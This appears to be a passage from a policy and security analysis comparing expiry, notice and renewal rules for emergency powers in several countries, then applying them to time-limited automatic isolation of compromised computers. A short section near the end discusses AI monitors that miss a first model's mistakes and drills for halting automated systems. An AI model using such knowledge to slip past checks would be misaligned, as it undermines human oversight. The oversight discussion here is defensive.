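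The courts disagreed with him about the threshold. On 16 January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed in *2026 FCA 6* (2026) that the use of the Act was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. It held that the cabinet lacked reasonable grounds to believe a national emergency existed. It also found that the measures infringed the constitutional right to freedom of expression. The rules on sharing financial information and freezing accounts violated the protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

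The government maintains that its measures were targeted, proportional and time-limited, and its lawyers argued that the first court had judged the decision with hindsight. That objection has some weight, because the cabinet had to act on what it knew in February 2022. But the "reasonable grounds to believe" test is already based on what the cabinet knew at the time. If the courts applied that test correctly, the declaration was unlawful, even though its short duration reduced the harm.

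Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal against these rulings, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The case is unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) says that courts in common-law countries have traditionally deferred to governments that declare emergencies.

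Only Parliament could have stopped the measures while they were in force. The Act required a vote in each House, and a defeat in either would have ended the emergency that day. The courts took almost two years to reach a first ruling, which was too late to prevent people from losing access to their bank accounts for days, though it could guide later governments.

### Britain's unused limits

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is the strictest of the three emergency statutes. Ministers can make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, but they must present them to Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is in a long recess, the government has to recall it. Parliament can also amend the regulations.

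Approved regulations still end after 30 days at most. Ministers can then make new ones, so an emergency could in theory continue for years, but Parliament must approve each set. Keeping regulations in force for a full year would take at least 12 votes in each House, whereas an American president can continue an emergency without a vote in Congress.

The Act limits what emergency measures can do, as well as how long they last. Ministers can't use it to ban strikes, impose military service, create offences that carry more than three months in prison or amend the Human Rights Act. These limits would still protect people if a frightened Parliament approved every renewal.

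During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government chose not to use these powers. Ministers argued that the Act was for emergencies that left no time to pass a new law. They relied instead on the Coronavirus Act 2020, most of which was due to expire after two years, and on public health legislation from 1984. Under the 1984 law, ministers could impose urgent restrictions immediately and wait up to 28 days, not counting long recesses, for Parliament's approval. Many lockdown rules took effect this way.

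Britain's experience therefore provides little evidence of how well the seven-day rule works. But it suggests that strict limits on one emergency power may have little effect if a government can use another law with weaker limits. The government also had other reasons for its choice of law, since a pandemic lasts much longer than 30 days and public health law was designed for infectious disease.

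### A court order without a hearing

Rule 65(b) deals with smaller emergencies. It lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the person it restrains. For example, if a former employee is about to publish a company's trade secrets, he might publish them before the judge can act if the court warns him and waits for his answer.

The company must show with sworn facts that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the employee can be heard. Its lawyer must also certify in writing what they did to notify him, or why notice should not be required. If the judge agrees, the order must state the date and hour of issue, describe the harm, and explain why it is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice.

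The order expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it once for a similar period if there is good cause, and must put the reasons on record. Any longer extension normally needs the employee's consent. The court must hold a hearing on a longer-lasting order as soon as possible. Before that hearing, the employee can ask the judge to cancel the order on two days' notice to the company, or less if the court allows.

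The rule also requires the company to provide security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. If the order was wrongful, the employee can claim his losses from the security, which gives the company a reason not to exaggerate. The federal government doesn't have to provide security when it asks for an order. None of the three emergency statutes makes the person seeking a restriction put up money in advance.

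The US Supreme Court enforced the expiry in *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974). In May 1970 a California court had temporarily ordered a union to stop a strike, and the case then moved to a federal court. The union went on strike again in November. The federal trial judge held that the order was still in force and fined the union $200,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the order had expired months earlier. It said that a court that wants to replace a temporary order with a longer one should issue an order that clearly does so.

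The order could end without the employers' agreement or a new ruling. But the union had to know when it had ended, and even the trial judge got that wrong. A person without a lawyer might have obeyed the order long after it expired.

### Telling other countries

Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state can suspend some of its obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, but it must officially proclaim the emergency. It can never suspend certain obligations, such as the prohibition of torture.

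Article 4(3) requires a state that suspends any of its obligations to inform the other parties immediately, through the UN Secretary-General. The notice must list the provisions involved and give the reasons. The state must send another notice on the date the suspension ends. Without this second notice, other countries can't tell whether the suspension is still in force. The American statute, by contrast, doesn't require an announcement when an emergency expires without being renewed.

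In 2001, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that when a state suspends rights in an emergency, its notice should include full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons, and copies of the relevant laws. The committee also expects another notice if the state extends the suspension.

In April 2020 the Committee said that some countries had failed to give formal notice of COVID-19 measures that seriously affected Covenant rights. Notice can still help other governments and the Committee ask questions, but it doesn't inform the people whose rights the state has restricted. They depend on the official proclamation and on domestic law.

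### Whether expiry dates restrain governments

Research on expiry dates in counter-terrorism laws is mixed. John Finn, in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), doubts that expiry dates produce the careful debate their supporters expect. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), stress that a law with an expiry date needs a serious review before it comes up for renewal. Both works study particular laws rather than comparing similar governments with and without expiry dates, so they can't show how long those laws would have lasted without them.

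Parliaments can renew measures as routinely as presidents do. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The law was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament renewed and replaced it repeatedly for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. France's government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. By the time the emergency ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

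Expiry had more effect in Canada. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament gave the authorities powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning that would lapse after five years unless both Houses extended them. In February 2007 the government asked for three more years, but it had no majority in the House of Commons and lost by 159 votes to 124, so the powers lapsed. Parliament restored them in 2013, when the governing party had a majority.

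In the United States, an expiry date gave opponents of mass surveillance a bargaining advantage. The law the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed on 1 June 2015. Its supporters needed a new law to restore it, and the one Congress passed the next day ended the government's bulk collection. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier, so members of Congress had information they had lacked at earlier renewals.

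These cases suggest that expiry restrains a government most when someone outside it must agree to the renewal, has reason to refuse and knows how the power has been used. Canada's government lacked a majority in 2007, and Congress in 2015 knew about the phone records. A legislature that the government controls, or that is told only that the threat continues, will probably renew the power. But it still has to vote in public, whereas a president who renews his own emergency does not need a vote.

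## Time-limited government powers over power grids and networks

Some emergency powers let a government give orders to the companies that run power grids, phone networks and other essential systems. These powers resemble isolating a laptop more than a national emergency does, because an order can require a company to disconnect something and must end within days. Officials make each decision, so none of these powers is automatic. The United States, Australia and India each cap a single order at 15 or 20 days, but a restriction can last much longer if officials keep issuing new orders.

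| Power | Trigger | Permitted measures | Longest single order | Notice | Who continues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president identifies a grid security emergency in writing | Whatever the energy secretary judges necessary for the grid's reliability | 15 days | Committees of Congress and the companies under the order | The secretary, after a new written finding by the president |
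| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, Part 3A | A minister finds a serious incident that no other regulatory system can resolve | Demands for information, orders to act, intervention by a government agency | 20 days | The company, which officials normally consult first | The minister, by a fresh authorisation |
| India's telecom suspension rules | A public emergency or a risk to public safety | Suspension of phone or internet services in a defined area | 15 days | A published order with reasons | Senior officials, by a new order |

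### An American power that no president seems to have used

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015. The section defines a grid security emergency as an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can destroy electronics) or geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun). The event must also harm, or be about to harm, the reliability of critical parts of the grid.

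Once the president has identified such an emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to take any measure he judges necessary, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". For example, he could tell a utility to disconnect a compromised control centre, or to cut power to one area to keep the rest of the grid working. He must first consult the industry and the authorities in Canada and Mexico, as far as the emergency allows.

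The secretary can reissue an order after 15 days only if the president makes a new written finding. Keeping an order in force for a year would take 24 such findings, whereas a president can continue a national emergency for a year with a single notice. However, nobody outside the executive branch has to agree, and orders can be renewed any number of times. The president can also find that the measure is still required, even if the emergency is over. This makes sense while a utility repairs damaged equipment, but it means the president doesn't have to show that any danger remains.

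The president must promptly tell the relevant committees of Congress what he has found and why. The section ties this duty to the finding that starts the emergency, so it is unclear whether he must also report later findings. The section does not require anyone to inform customers who lose power because of an order.

The federal regulation *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (eCFR, 2018) sets out the Energy Department's process. After the president issues a directive, an internal council holds at least one emergency meeting, sets up task groups and sends recommendations to the secretary. The secretary can choose a faster procedure but can't act before the president issues the directive. Because intruders spread quickly, a utility would have to contain a cyberattack by itself at first. Section 215A seems better suited to coordinating many utilities over the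 following days.

A utility can petition to end an order early by showing that the emergency is over and that it has sufficiently taken the required protective measures. That test works poorly for an order that was mistaken from the start, because there was no emergency to end. The utility can instead ask the secretary to reconsider, and he may suspend the order while he does. He has no fixed deadline for answering, so the 15 days could run out first.

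If a utility prudently spends substantial sums to comply with an order and can't recover them through normal prices, the federal energy regulator must create a way for it to do so. When an order protects the supply to a critical defence facility, that facility pays the extra cost. If obeying an order causes a utility to break reliability rules, this doesn't count as a violation unless the utility acts with gross negligence.

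No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency. When President Trump declared an emergency over the grid in August 2026, he used the sanctions law IEEPA. According to the White House, his order lets the energy secretary ban transactions in foreign grid equipment that pose an undue risk. It also lets the secretary require utilities to isolate, disconnect or remove equipment they have already installed. The secretary must first consider reliability, safety and the supply of replacements.

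Some of these measures resemble what section 215A might be used for, but they have no 15-day limit. A reasonable explanation is that replacing suspect equipment takes years and no particular attack has to be imminent. Still, choosing them over section 215A resembles the British government's decision not to use the Civil Contingencies Act during the pandemic.

### Ninety-day orders for power plants

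An older part of the Federal Power Act, section 202(c), gives better evidence of how renewals work because the Energy Department uses it often. It lets the department order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates during a shortage or another emergency, without a presidential finding. An order that might conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days, but the department can renew it for as long as it considers necessary.

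The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026 that led to such orders. Of these, 23 began in 2025 or 2026, including ten heat waves in 2026. The department extended its orders for only two of the heat waves, but it extended them for all seven power plants that it ordered to stay open past their planned retirement.

Grid operators had asked for help with the heat wave, and a heat wave ends by itself. They don't appear to have asked for the orders that keep retiring plants open. An owner's reasons for closing an old plant will be much the same after 90 days, so the government can make its original case for the order again at every renewal.

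The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that, the department ordered it to stay available, citing a shortage of electricity in the region that summer. In August the department renewed the order, saying that high demand would continue into other seasons. Opponents of the order put the net cost of the first 90 days at $53 million, in a court brief cited by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

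In September 2026, 16 months after the first order, a federal appeals court struck down the department's action. It held that section 202(c) covers only risks that require an immediate response from the department, and that planned retirements are a matter for state regulators. Yet on 13 November the department issued another order for the same plant, valid until 12 February 2027 (*2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). Going by the listed dates, this is the seventh order in a row, and the series will have lasted 630 days when this one expires. The department's summary doesn't mention the ruling.

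A long chain of renewals isn't always an abuse. From June 2017 to March 2019, also about 630 days, repeated orders kept two coal units in Virginia available while a new transmission facility was being built, so the renewals depended on a project that would eventually be finished. In the Campbell case, the department had predicted by August 2025 that the emergency would probably continue in later years, which gave it a reason to renew indefinitely.

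### How Australia's government can enter a company's systems

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act allows a government agency to work on a company's computers itself, which is more intrusive than ordering a utility to act. Part 3A has separate rules on consultation, notification, duration and revocation.

According to a flowchart from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, the department's secretary, its most senior official, applies to the minister for authority to take specific action. The minister must be satisfied that the incident is affecting a critical infrastructure asset and that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to the national interest. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system could resolve the incident, which makes Part 3A a last resort.

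The minister can authorise three measures. The first two are directions from the secretary to the company, either to hand over information or to carry out a specified action. The secretary gives these after consulting the company and checking that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. The third is an intervention, in which the secretary asks the Australian Signals Directorate to deal with the incident directly, for example by removing malicious software or disconnecting a computer. An intervention requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and the company must be unwilling or unable to resolve the incident.

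The Act therefore requires more approval for more intrusive measures, much as Ghanem's framework does for software, but it applies the same maximum of 20 days to all three. A shorter limit for interventions would have been more consistent, because a government team inside a hospital's network causes much more disruption than a request for documents. The minister can set a shorter period in a particular case and can issue a new authorisation when one expires.

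A company has limited ways to challenge the decision. The Australian Parliament's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) created Part 3A and exempted decisions under that part from the country's main judicial review statute. The company could still argue under the constitution that the minister had exceeded her legal authority, but that remedy is narrower and probably slower, and a court might not rule within 20 days.

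No intervention under Part 3A appears to have become public. After intruders stole customer data from the telecom company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022, the home affairs minister complained that the law had been of little use. The power was designed for attacks that stop an essential service, but these companies kept operating and the harm came from the stolen data.

Parliament responded by widening the law. The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) allows a system that stores business-critical data to count as part of the infrastructure it serves. It also lets the government issue directions after incidents other than cyberattacks, such as floods, though interventions remain limited to cyber incidents. The range of incidents that can trigger an emergency power can therefore grow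 even if its time limit stays the same.

### India's 24-hour confirmation

Indian governments have used their power far more often, suspending mobile internet during riots, protests and even school examinations, usually to stop rumours or cheating. Rules issued in November 2024 replaced those from 2017. The home secretary, the senior civil servant responsible for home affairs in the central government or in a state, normally issues the order.

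If there is no time to reach the home secretary, a lower-ranking authorised official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. If the home secretary had only a veto, the order would stay in force when nobody responded. Requiring confirmation lets the official act quickly and limits an unconfirmed mistake to one day.

The rule protects people less when the shutdown is short. If a state switches off mobile data for four hours during an examination, service returns long before anyone has to confirm the order. It also returns before the deadline for the next safeguard, a review committee that must meet within five days to decide whether the order was lawful. The committee's members are all senior government officials, so even a prompt review isn't independent.

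Officials must also publish orders with reasons. India's Supreme Court had required publication in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), a case about the shutdown that began in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The authorities gave the court only a sample of their orders, saying there were too many to produce. The court held that people need to see an order to challenge it, that an indefinite suspension is unlawful, and that officials must review suspensions every seven days.

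The court left the decision about restoring services to the authorities. They brought back slow mobile internet in stages from January 2020, but fast connections returned only in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began. Until then, officials renewed the restrictions through a series of short orders. The central government added the 15-day limit to the rules in November 2020, while these renewals were continuing.

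The 15-day limit on each order did not prevent a long shutdown in Manipur. After ethnic violence broke out in the north-eastern state in May 2023, its government suspended mobile internet and kept extending the suspension, typically by five days at a time. Mobile data stayed off for most people until 23 September. At five days an order, a suspension of 143 days would take about 29 orders, each within the limit. The state switched mobile data off again three days later, and most districts got it back only in December.

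The violence was severe, and the state had reason to fear that false rumours would provoke revenge attacks. But the shutdown also made it harder to learn what was happening. Footage of a mob assaulting two women on 4 May spread widely only in July, and arrests followed the national outcry it caused. The shutdown probably contributed to that delay, although the police had received a complaint in May and could have acted on it. An emergency measure that restricts information can hide facts that officials need to decide whether to renew it.

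Authorities often failed to publish their orders, too. The Manipur High Court had to tell the state to put its suspension orders online. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept nationwide records of shutdowns, so the central government couldn't say how often they happened or whether they worked. In 2024 the Supreme Court told Jammu and Kashmir to publish its review orders. Rules issued later that year require suspension orders to be published, but apparently not the review committee's findings.

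India's rules contain most of the safeguards a short emergency power could have, including expiry, quick confirmation, notice and review. Their weakness is that officials of the same government decide every renewal, and nothing limits the total length of successive orders.

### A law that lapsed because Congress did not act

Expiry can also end a law that most people involved want to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is an ordinary American law rather than an emergency measure, but Congress gave it a ten-year term so that lawmakers would revisit it. It lapsed when the term ended on 30 September 2025, the day before the federal government shut down in a dispute over funding.

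The law encourages companies to share information about attacks with the government and one another. A bank that detects an intruder can send the attacker's network addresses to rival banks without risking an antitrust claim. According to *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, the Act also protects companies from liability for monitoring their own systems, exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves trade secrets. When the Act lapsed, these protections ended for new activity but still covered information that companies had already shared.

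The Act also authorises companies to operate defensive measures, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes. This is relevant to automatic containment, in which software monitors employees' traffic to determine whom to isolate. During the lapse, a company could probably still have monitored and isolated employees, since it owns the machines and usually has its employees' consent, but it would have had one fewer defence in court.

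| Date | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ends |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives the law until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The law lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | A new extension, until 30 September 2026, takes effect |
| September 2026 | Congress extends the law until 11 December 2026 |

The first gap lasted six weeks. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that the gap seems to have had limited effect on data-sharing, but gives no figures. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law. The February extension did apply retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). But nobody could rely on that in October 2025, so a cautious company's lawyers would have had good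 reason to advise against sharing.

Few lawmakers seem to have wanted the law to end. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes broad bipartisan support and one main obstacle, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and wants a long-term renewal to address his concerns about free speech. Congress has therefore attached each short extension to a funding bill, so the law's survival depends on unrelated disputes, such as the one in January over immigration enforcement funding.

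The expiry date hasn't produced the intended review either. The first two extensions changed only the end date. A deadline gives lawmakers a reason to reconsider a law, but when it coincides with a funding crisis, the easiest way to meet it is to extend the law unchanged.

A lapse could do more damage now than in 2025. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses, depends on the law's protections. These groups have lobbied for renewal and may overstate the danger, but uncertainty about renewal is likely to matter more for a new programme that companies are still deciding whether to join.

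The latest extension came from a stopgap funding bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026) reports that the Senate passed its version by 90 votes to 6. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law until 2035 and update it to cover AI used for cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill as of early November 2026. An attempt to start debate failed in July, when Democrats objected to the bill's overall cost and to the president's military actions involving Iran.

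## How the cases differ on expiry, notice and overreaction, and what design follows

The last column of this table shows how much the cases differ in what happens when nobody acts. The law on sharing cybersecurity information lapsed when Congress failed to act, whereas an account that Defender has disabled stays disabled.

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Who is told | Who may renew | If nobody responds |
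|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender isolates a computer | A confident verdict that an intruder is using it | Limited, but the length is unpublished | Security staff and, on Windows, the user | Not specified | Isolation ends |
| Defender disables an account | A confident verdict that an intruder controls it | No limit | Security staff | No renewal needed | The account stays disabled |
| Canale's simulation | A "malicious" verdict with confidence of at least 0.8 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
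| Five Eyes guidance on AI agents | A person approves a high-impact action | No limit recommended | Human reviewers | Not addressed | The agent doesn't act |
| Gun alerts in Baltimore County schools | Software flags an object and a reviewer forwards the image | No limit | Safety staff, principals and police | No renewal needed | The alert stays open |
| DOTS traffic filter | A request from the network under attack | One hour recommended | The requesting network | The requesting network's software | Filtering ends |
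| Route flap damping | A route changes too often | By default, an hour at most after the last change | Nobody | Nobody, but further changes extend it | The route returns |
| US market-wide trading halt | A fall of 7 or 13 per cent | 15 minutes | The public | Nobody | Trading resumes |
| US national emergency | The president's declaration | One year | Congress and the public | The president | The emergency ends |
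| Indian internet suspension | An official's order in a public emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if unconfirmed | The public, through a published order | Senior officials | The suspension ends |

Two of these measures continue if nobody responds, and both led to failures that an end time could have limited. In Enriquez's test network, Defender disabled the account of the only administrator who could have restored the other accounts. At Kenwood, the principal reported a gun alert 11 minutes after staff had cancelled it. But an end time does little if the person who benefits from a measure can renew it alone, as American presidents do.

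A company can't simply copy the stock exchanges, because an intruder may reconnect when a laptop's isolation ends. The company has to decide how long the isolation should last and what the laptop can do afterwards.

### How long the clock should run

Suppose the time until a person responds follows an exponential distribution, which means that a response is equally likely in any given minute, however long the machine has already waited. If the average wait is m, the chance that a clock of length T runs out before anyone responds is

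e^(−T/m).

If an on-call engineer takes 30 minutes on average to respond, a one-hour time limit will expire before the engineer responds 13.5 per cent of the time, and a two-hour limit 1.8 per cent of the time. A company without an on-call engineer might take four hours on average at night, and a two-hour limit would then expire before anyone responds 61 per cent of the time.

A longer time limit also prolongs mistaken isolations. If the engineer releases a wrongly isolated machine as soon as she responds, the isolation lasts m(1 − e^(−T/m)) on average.

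| Clock | Runs out first, m = 30 minutes | Average wrongful isolation, m = 30 minutes | Runs out first, m = 4 hours | Average wrongful isolation, m = 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 26 minutes | 78% | 53 minutes |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 29 minutes | 61% | 94 minutes |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 30 minutes | 37% | 152 minutes |
| 12 hours | Practically never | 30 minutes | 5% | 228 minutes |

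For the company that responds quickly, extending the time limit from one hour to two lengthens the average mistaken isolation by less than four minutes and prevents most premature releases. For the slow company, it adds 41 minutes, and most isolations still expire before anyone has looked at them. The slow company would gain more from responding faster than from changing the time limit.

A company that measures its own response times should use the average in this formula. The median is usually lower and makes the clock look safer than it is. If the times behind the 28.7-minute median for human review in Canale's simulation were exponential, the average would be about 41 minutes, and a one-hour clock would run out first 23 per cent of the time. (The 28.7 minutes probably include detection, so the reviewers themselves would be somewhat faster.)

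The exponential model also leaves out nights when the engineer doesn't wake up. Suppose her phone is off one night in ten, and nobody responds until the day shift arrives six hours later. A one-hour clock then runs out before anyone responds 22 per cent of the time, and a two-hour clock 12 per cent. Any clock shorter than six hours runs out too early on at least one night in ten.

Calling a second engineer helps more than extending the time limit. If the software calls both engineers at once and their response times are independent, the first response takes 15 minutes on average, and a one-hour limit is as safe as a two-hour limit with one engineer. Both phones would be off on one night in a hundred.

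### Leases

Computer scientists faced a similar trade-off with shared files. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file doesn't have to fetch it from the server each time, but the copy becomes outdated when someone changes the original. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server grant the workstation a lease on the file for a fixed term. During the term, nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits until the lease ends and then accepts the change.

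A short lease keeps that wait short. It also reduces how long a workstation can delay other people over a file it no longer uses. A long lease saves messages, because the workstation renews it less often. If the workstation reads the file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers about 1 + Rt reads. Renewal traffic is therefore 1/(1 + Rt) of the traffic needed to check with the server at every read.

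Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to about 10 per cent, and a 30-second lease would cut it to just under 4 per cent. But these checks made up only 30 per cent of the server's traffic to begin with, so the longer lease would save only another 2 per cent of the total, while tripling the longest wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton therefore favoured about ten seconds.

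The quick responder's time limit works the same way, since most of the benefit comes in the first two hours. Gray and Cheriton also let the server set a different term for each file, down to zero for a file that many people keep changing. A company could likewise set a longer time limit for a laptop than for a shared server.

Unlike ordinary leases, which expire, the later version of the Andrew file system in effect granted leases with no end and relied on the server to announce changes. If an announcement didn't get through, a workstation could keep using an outdated copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. The principal at Kenwood had a similar problem, but no routine check would have corrected her.

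Leases also depend on accurate clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may accept a change while the workstation still relies on its lease. With an isolation timer, an intruder who controls the laptop can set its clock forward to end the isolation early, so the timer should run somewhere else, such as on the security service's server.

Leases protect files against crashes and lost messages, but not against every Byzantine failure, in which a component misbehaves arbitrarily. An isolated laptop may misbehave in this way because an attacker controls it.

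### When the attacker waits

The main objection to automatic expiry is that an intruder loses very little by waiting for the isolation to end. If he knows it lasts two hours, he can program his software to sleep for three.

In April 2025, an attack on an American chemicals company continued after a short automatic restriction expired. *Auto-Color Backdoor* (Rayner and Finn, 2025) describes the case; both authors work for Darktrace, the company's security vendor. After an intruder exploited a server exposed to the internet, Darktrace's software restricted the server to its usual pattern of connections for 30 minutes. About ten hours later the server downloaded a malicious script, and about a day after the break-in it downloaded the Auto-Color backdoor. Darktrace's analysts then extended the restrictions by 24 hours, which gave the customer time to investigate.

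If Auto-Color can't reach its operator, it suppresses most of its malicious behaviour, sleeps and tries again later. A compromised machine can therefore look almost clean for as long as it is isolated. Rayner and Finn don't suggest that the intruder also waited on purpose.

At expiry, the software could restore all of a machine's connections or only some of them. The earlier figures help to compare these options with continued isolation. An unchecked attack costs $500 a minute, and isolation costs $20 a minute for the laptop and $2,000 for the server. Suppose a restricted state removes a tenth of the machine's usefulness and leaves the attacker able to do a tenth of the damage. (Both tenths are assumptions.) If nobody has examined the machine, each further minute has these expected costs:

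| Machine and probability of a real threat | Keep isolated | Restrict | Release fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 9 in 10 | $20 | $47 | $450 |
| Laptop, 1 in 15 | $20 | $5 | $33 |
| Server, 9 in 10 | $2,000 | $245 | $450 |
| Server, 1 in 15 | $2,000 | $203 | $33 |

The restricted state leads to the smallest loss in two of the four rows and never the largest, so it is a sensible default when nobody has reviewed the case. A laptop that is probably compromised should stay isolated, and the timer on its isolation can run overnight. Full release is best for the server when the alarm is doubtful.

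These results depend on a well-chosen restriction. One that removed half of the server's usefulness would cost $1,045 a minute at the higher probability, which is more than full release would cost. Darktrace's approach, which allows only a machine's usual connections, probably interrupts little work. But it gives little protection if the machine normally sends large files to many outside addresses, because an intruder can do the same.

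The company could also let the software renew isolation, but only if it finds fresh evidence. However, isolation suppresses much of that evidence. Auto-Color would produce little except failed attempts to connect, so the software should count those as fresh evidence and shouldn't treat a lack of activity as proof that the machine is clean. An attacker who wants to keep a machine offline could keep supplying new evidence, so renewals should be limited even when the evidence is fresh.

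Renewal by a second authority avoids that problem if the authority is a person who can check the evidence. As with emergency laws, renewal works best when it requires the agreement of someone with a reason to refuse. For a long isolation, the company might require agreement from the head of the accounts department, who has to manage without the laptop.

A second AI model is a weaker safeguard because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this, mainly for flaws in code. The measure is the rate at which a checker misses the first model's mistakes, divided by the rate at which it misses comparable mistakes from other sources. If a checker normally misses one mistake in ten and the ratio is 5, it misses half of the first model's mistakes. The paper also cites research showing that as models become more capable, their errors become more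 alike.

### Notice and cancellation

Different people need different information about the same isolation.

| Recipient | Content | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the machine | What the software did and why, what still works, when the measure ends and how to challenge it | Screen and text message |
| The on-call engineers | The evidence, the machine's role, the end time and how to release it | Phone call, then a page that works without a company account |
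| The manager of the affected department | Which machines are offline, until when, and what work may be late | Text message |
| Other security staff | That the company's own software imposed the restriction | The top of every related alert |

The last row would have helped the analysts who mistook Defender's restrictions for an attack. They were looking at alerts about an intruder, so the explanation should appear in those alerts.

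An intruder may also be reading the screen, so the reason shown there should be general, such as "unusual file transfers", and omit the exact trigger. The end time is harder to withhold because the employee needs it to plan her work. If the machine will enter only a restricted state at that time, the intruder gains less from knowing it.

Anyone can fake a message telling an employee that her computer has been isolated and giving her a number to call. The real notice should direct her to a number already printed on the machine, so that a criminal can't supply his own.

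Microsoft keeps an isolated computer connected to its security service, which helps staff investigate, but the notice also needs to reach them by a route outside their company's network, such as the mobile phone network. That route shouldn't depend on an account that the software can disable, because an engineer who can't sign in can't open the page that explains why.

The engineers may not read the message, so the system should ask them to confirm receipt, and it should call a manager if neither does so within, say, ten minutes. Confirming receipt shouldn't stop the isolation timer, because a half-asleep engineer could then tap a button and leave the machine offline until she remembered it. Only a recorded decision to release the machine or renew the isolation should change the end time.

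The system should send a cancellation to everyone who received the alert, through the same channels, and repeat it until each person confirms. The cancellation will still miss people who were forwarded a copy of the alert, so each alert should include a line such as "Valid until 03:20, then call before acting", which remains visible in a screenshot.

Gray and Cheriton describe a method that could make cancellation more reliable. For files that many workstations use, the server regularly extends all the leases together. When someone wants to change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension, and its lease expires without a separate message to each workstation. An alert page could show an alarm as current only while the security office keeps confirming it. If confirmation stopped, the page would change to "unconfirmed, call the security office". It shouldn't show an all-clear, because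 the connection might have failed during a real attack.

### Limits on overreaction

A cap limits how many machines or accounts the software can restrict before a person agrees to more. It should count machines and accounts instead of attacks, because suspicion from one attack can spread to linked people and machines. For this reason, analysts using Canale's recommended system opened an average of 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 1.2 under tuned rules. If every case file led to an isolation, one intruder could cause about four isolations.

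A cap of 3 per cent in a company with 1,000 machines allows 30 isolations, which could include every computer in the payroll office on payday. The company also needs a cap for each department and a rule against isolating a machine and its backup together. Both caps should count every isolation in the past 24 hours. If they counted only current ones, the software could isolate one group of machines after another until it had interrupted the whole company.

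An attacker can use up the cap by setting off alarms on unimportant laptops, then attack other machines. Once the software reaches the cap, it should therefore still be able to place milder restrictions on more machines, and should urgently call the engineers. Those restrictions need their own, higher cap.

Some isolations do too much harm even when the total number is low. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a check that first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network to see whether it would cut off something essential, such as the only DNS server. They report no test of how well this check works. Their system also prepares a script to reverse each action it proposes, but a person has to run the script, and they describe no automatic expiry.

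The software must never disable every account that could reverse its actions, so the emergency account suggested earlier for Defender should have a spare. There should also be one computer that the software can't isolate, since a working account is little use if every machine is offline. Limiting these accounts to little more than reversing containment would make them less useful to attackers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills that time how long people take to halt an automatic system. Unannounced drills at night would test the emergency accounts and provide a realistic value for m.

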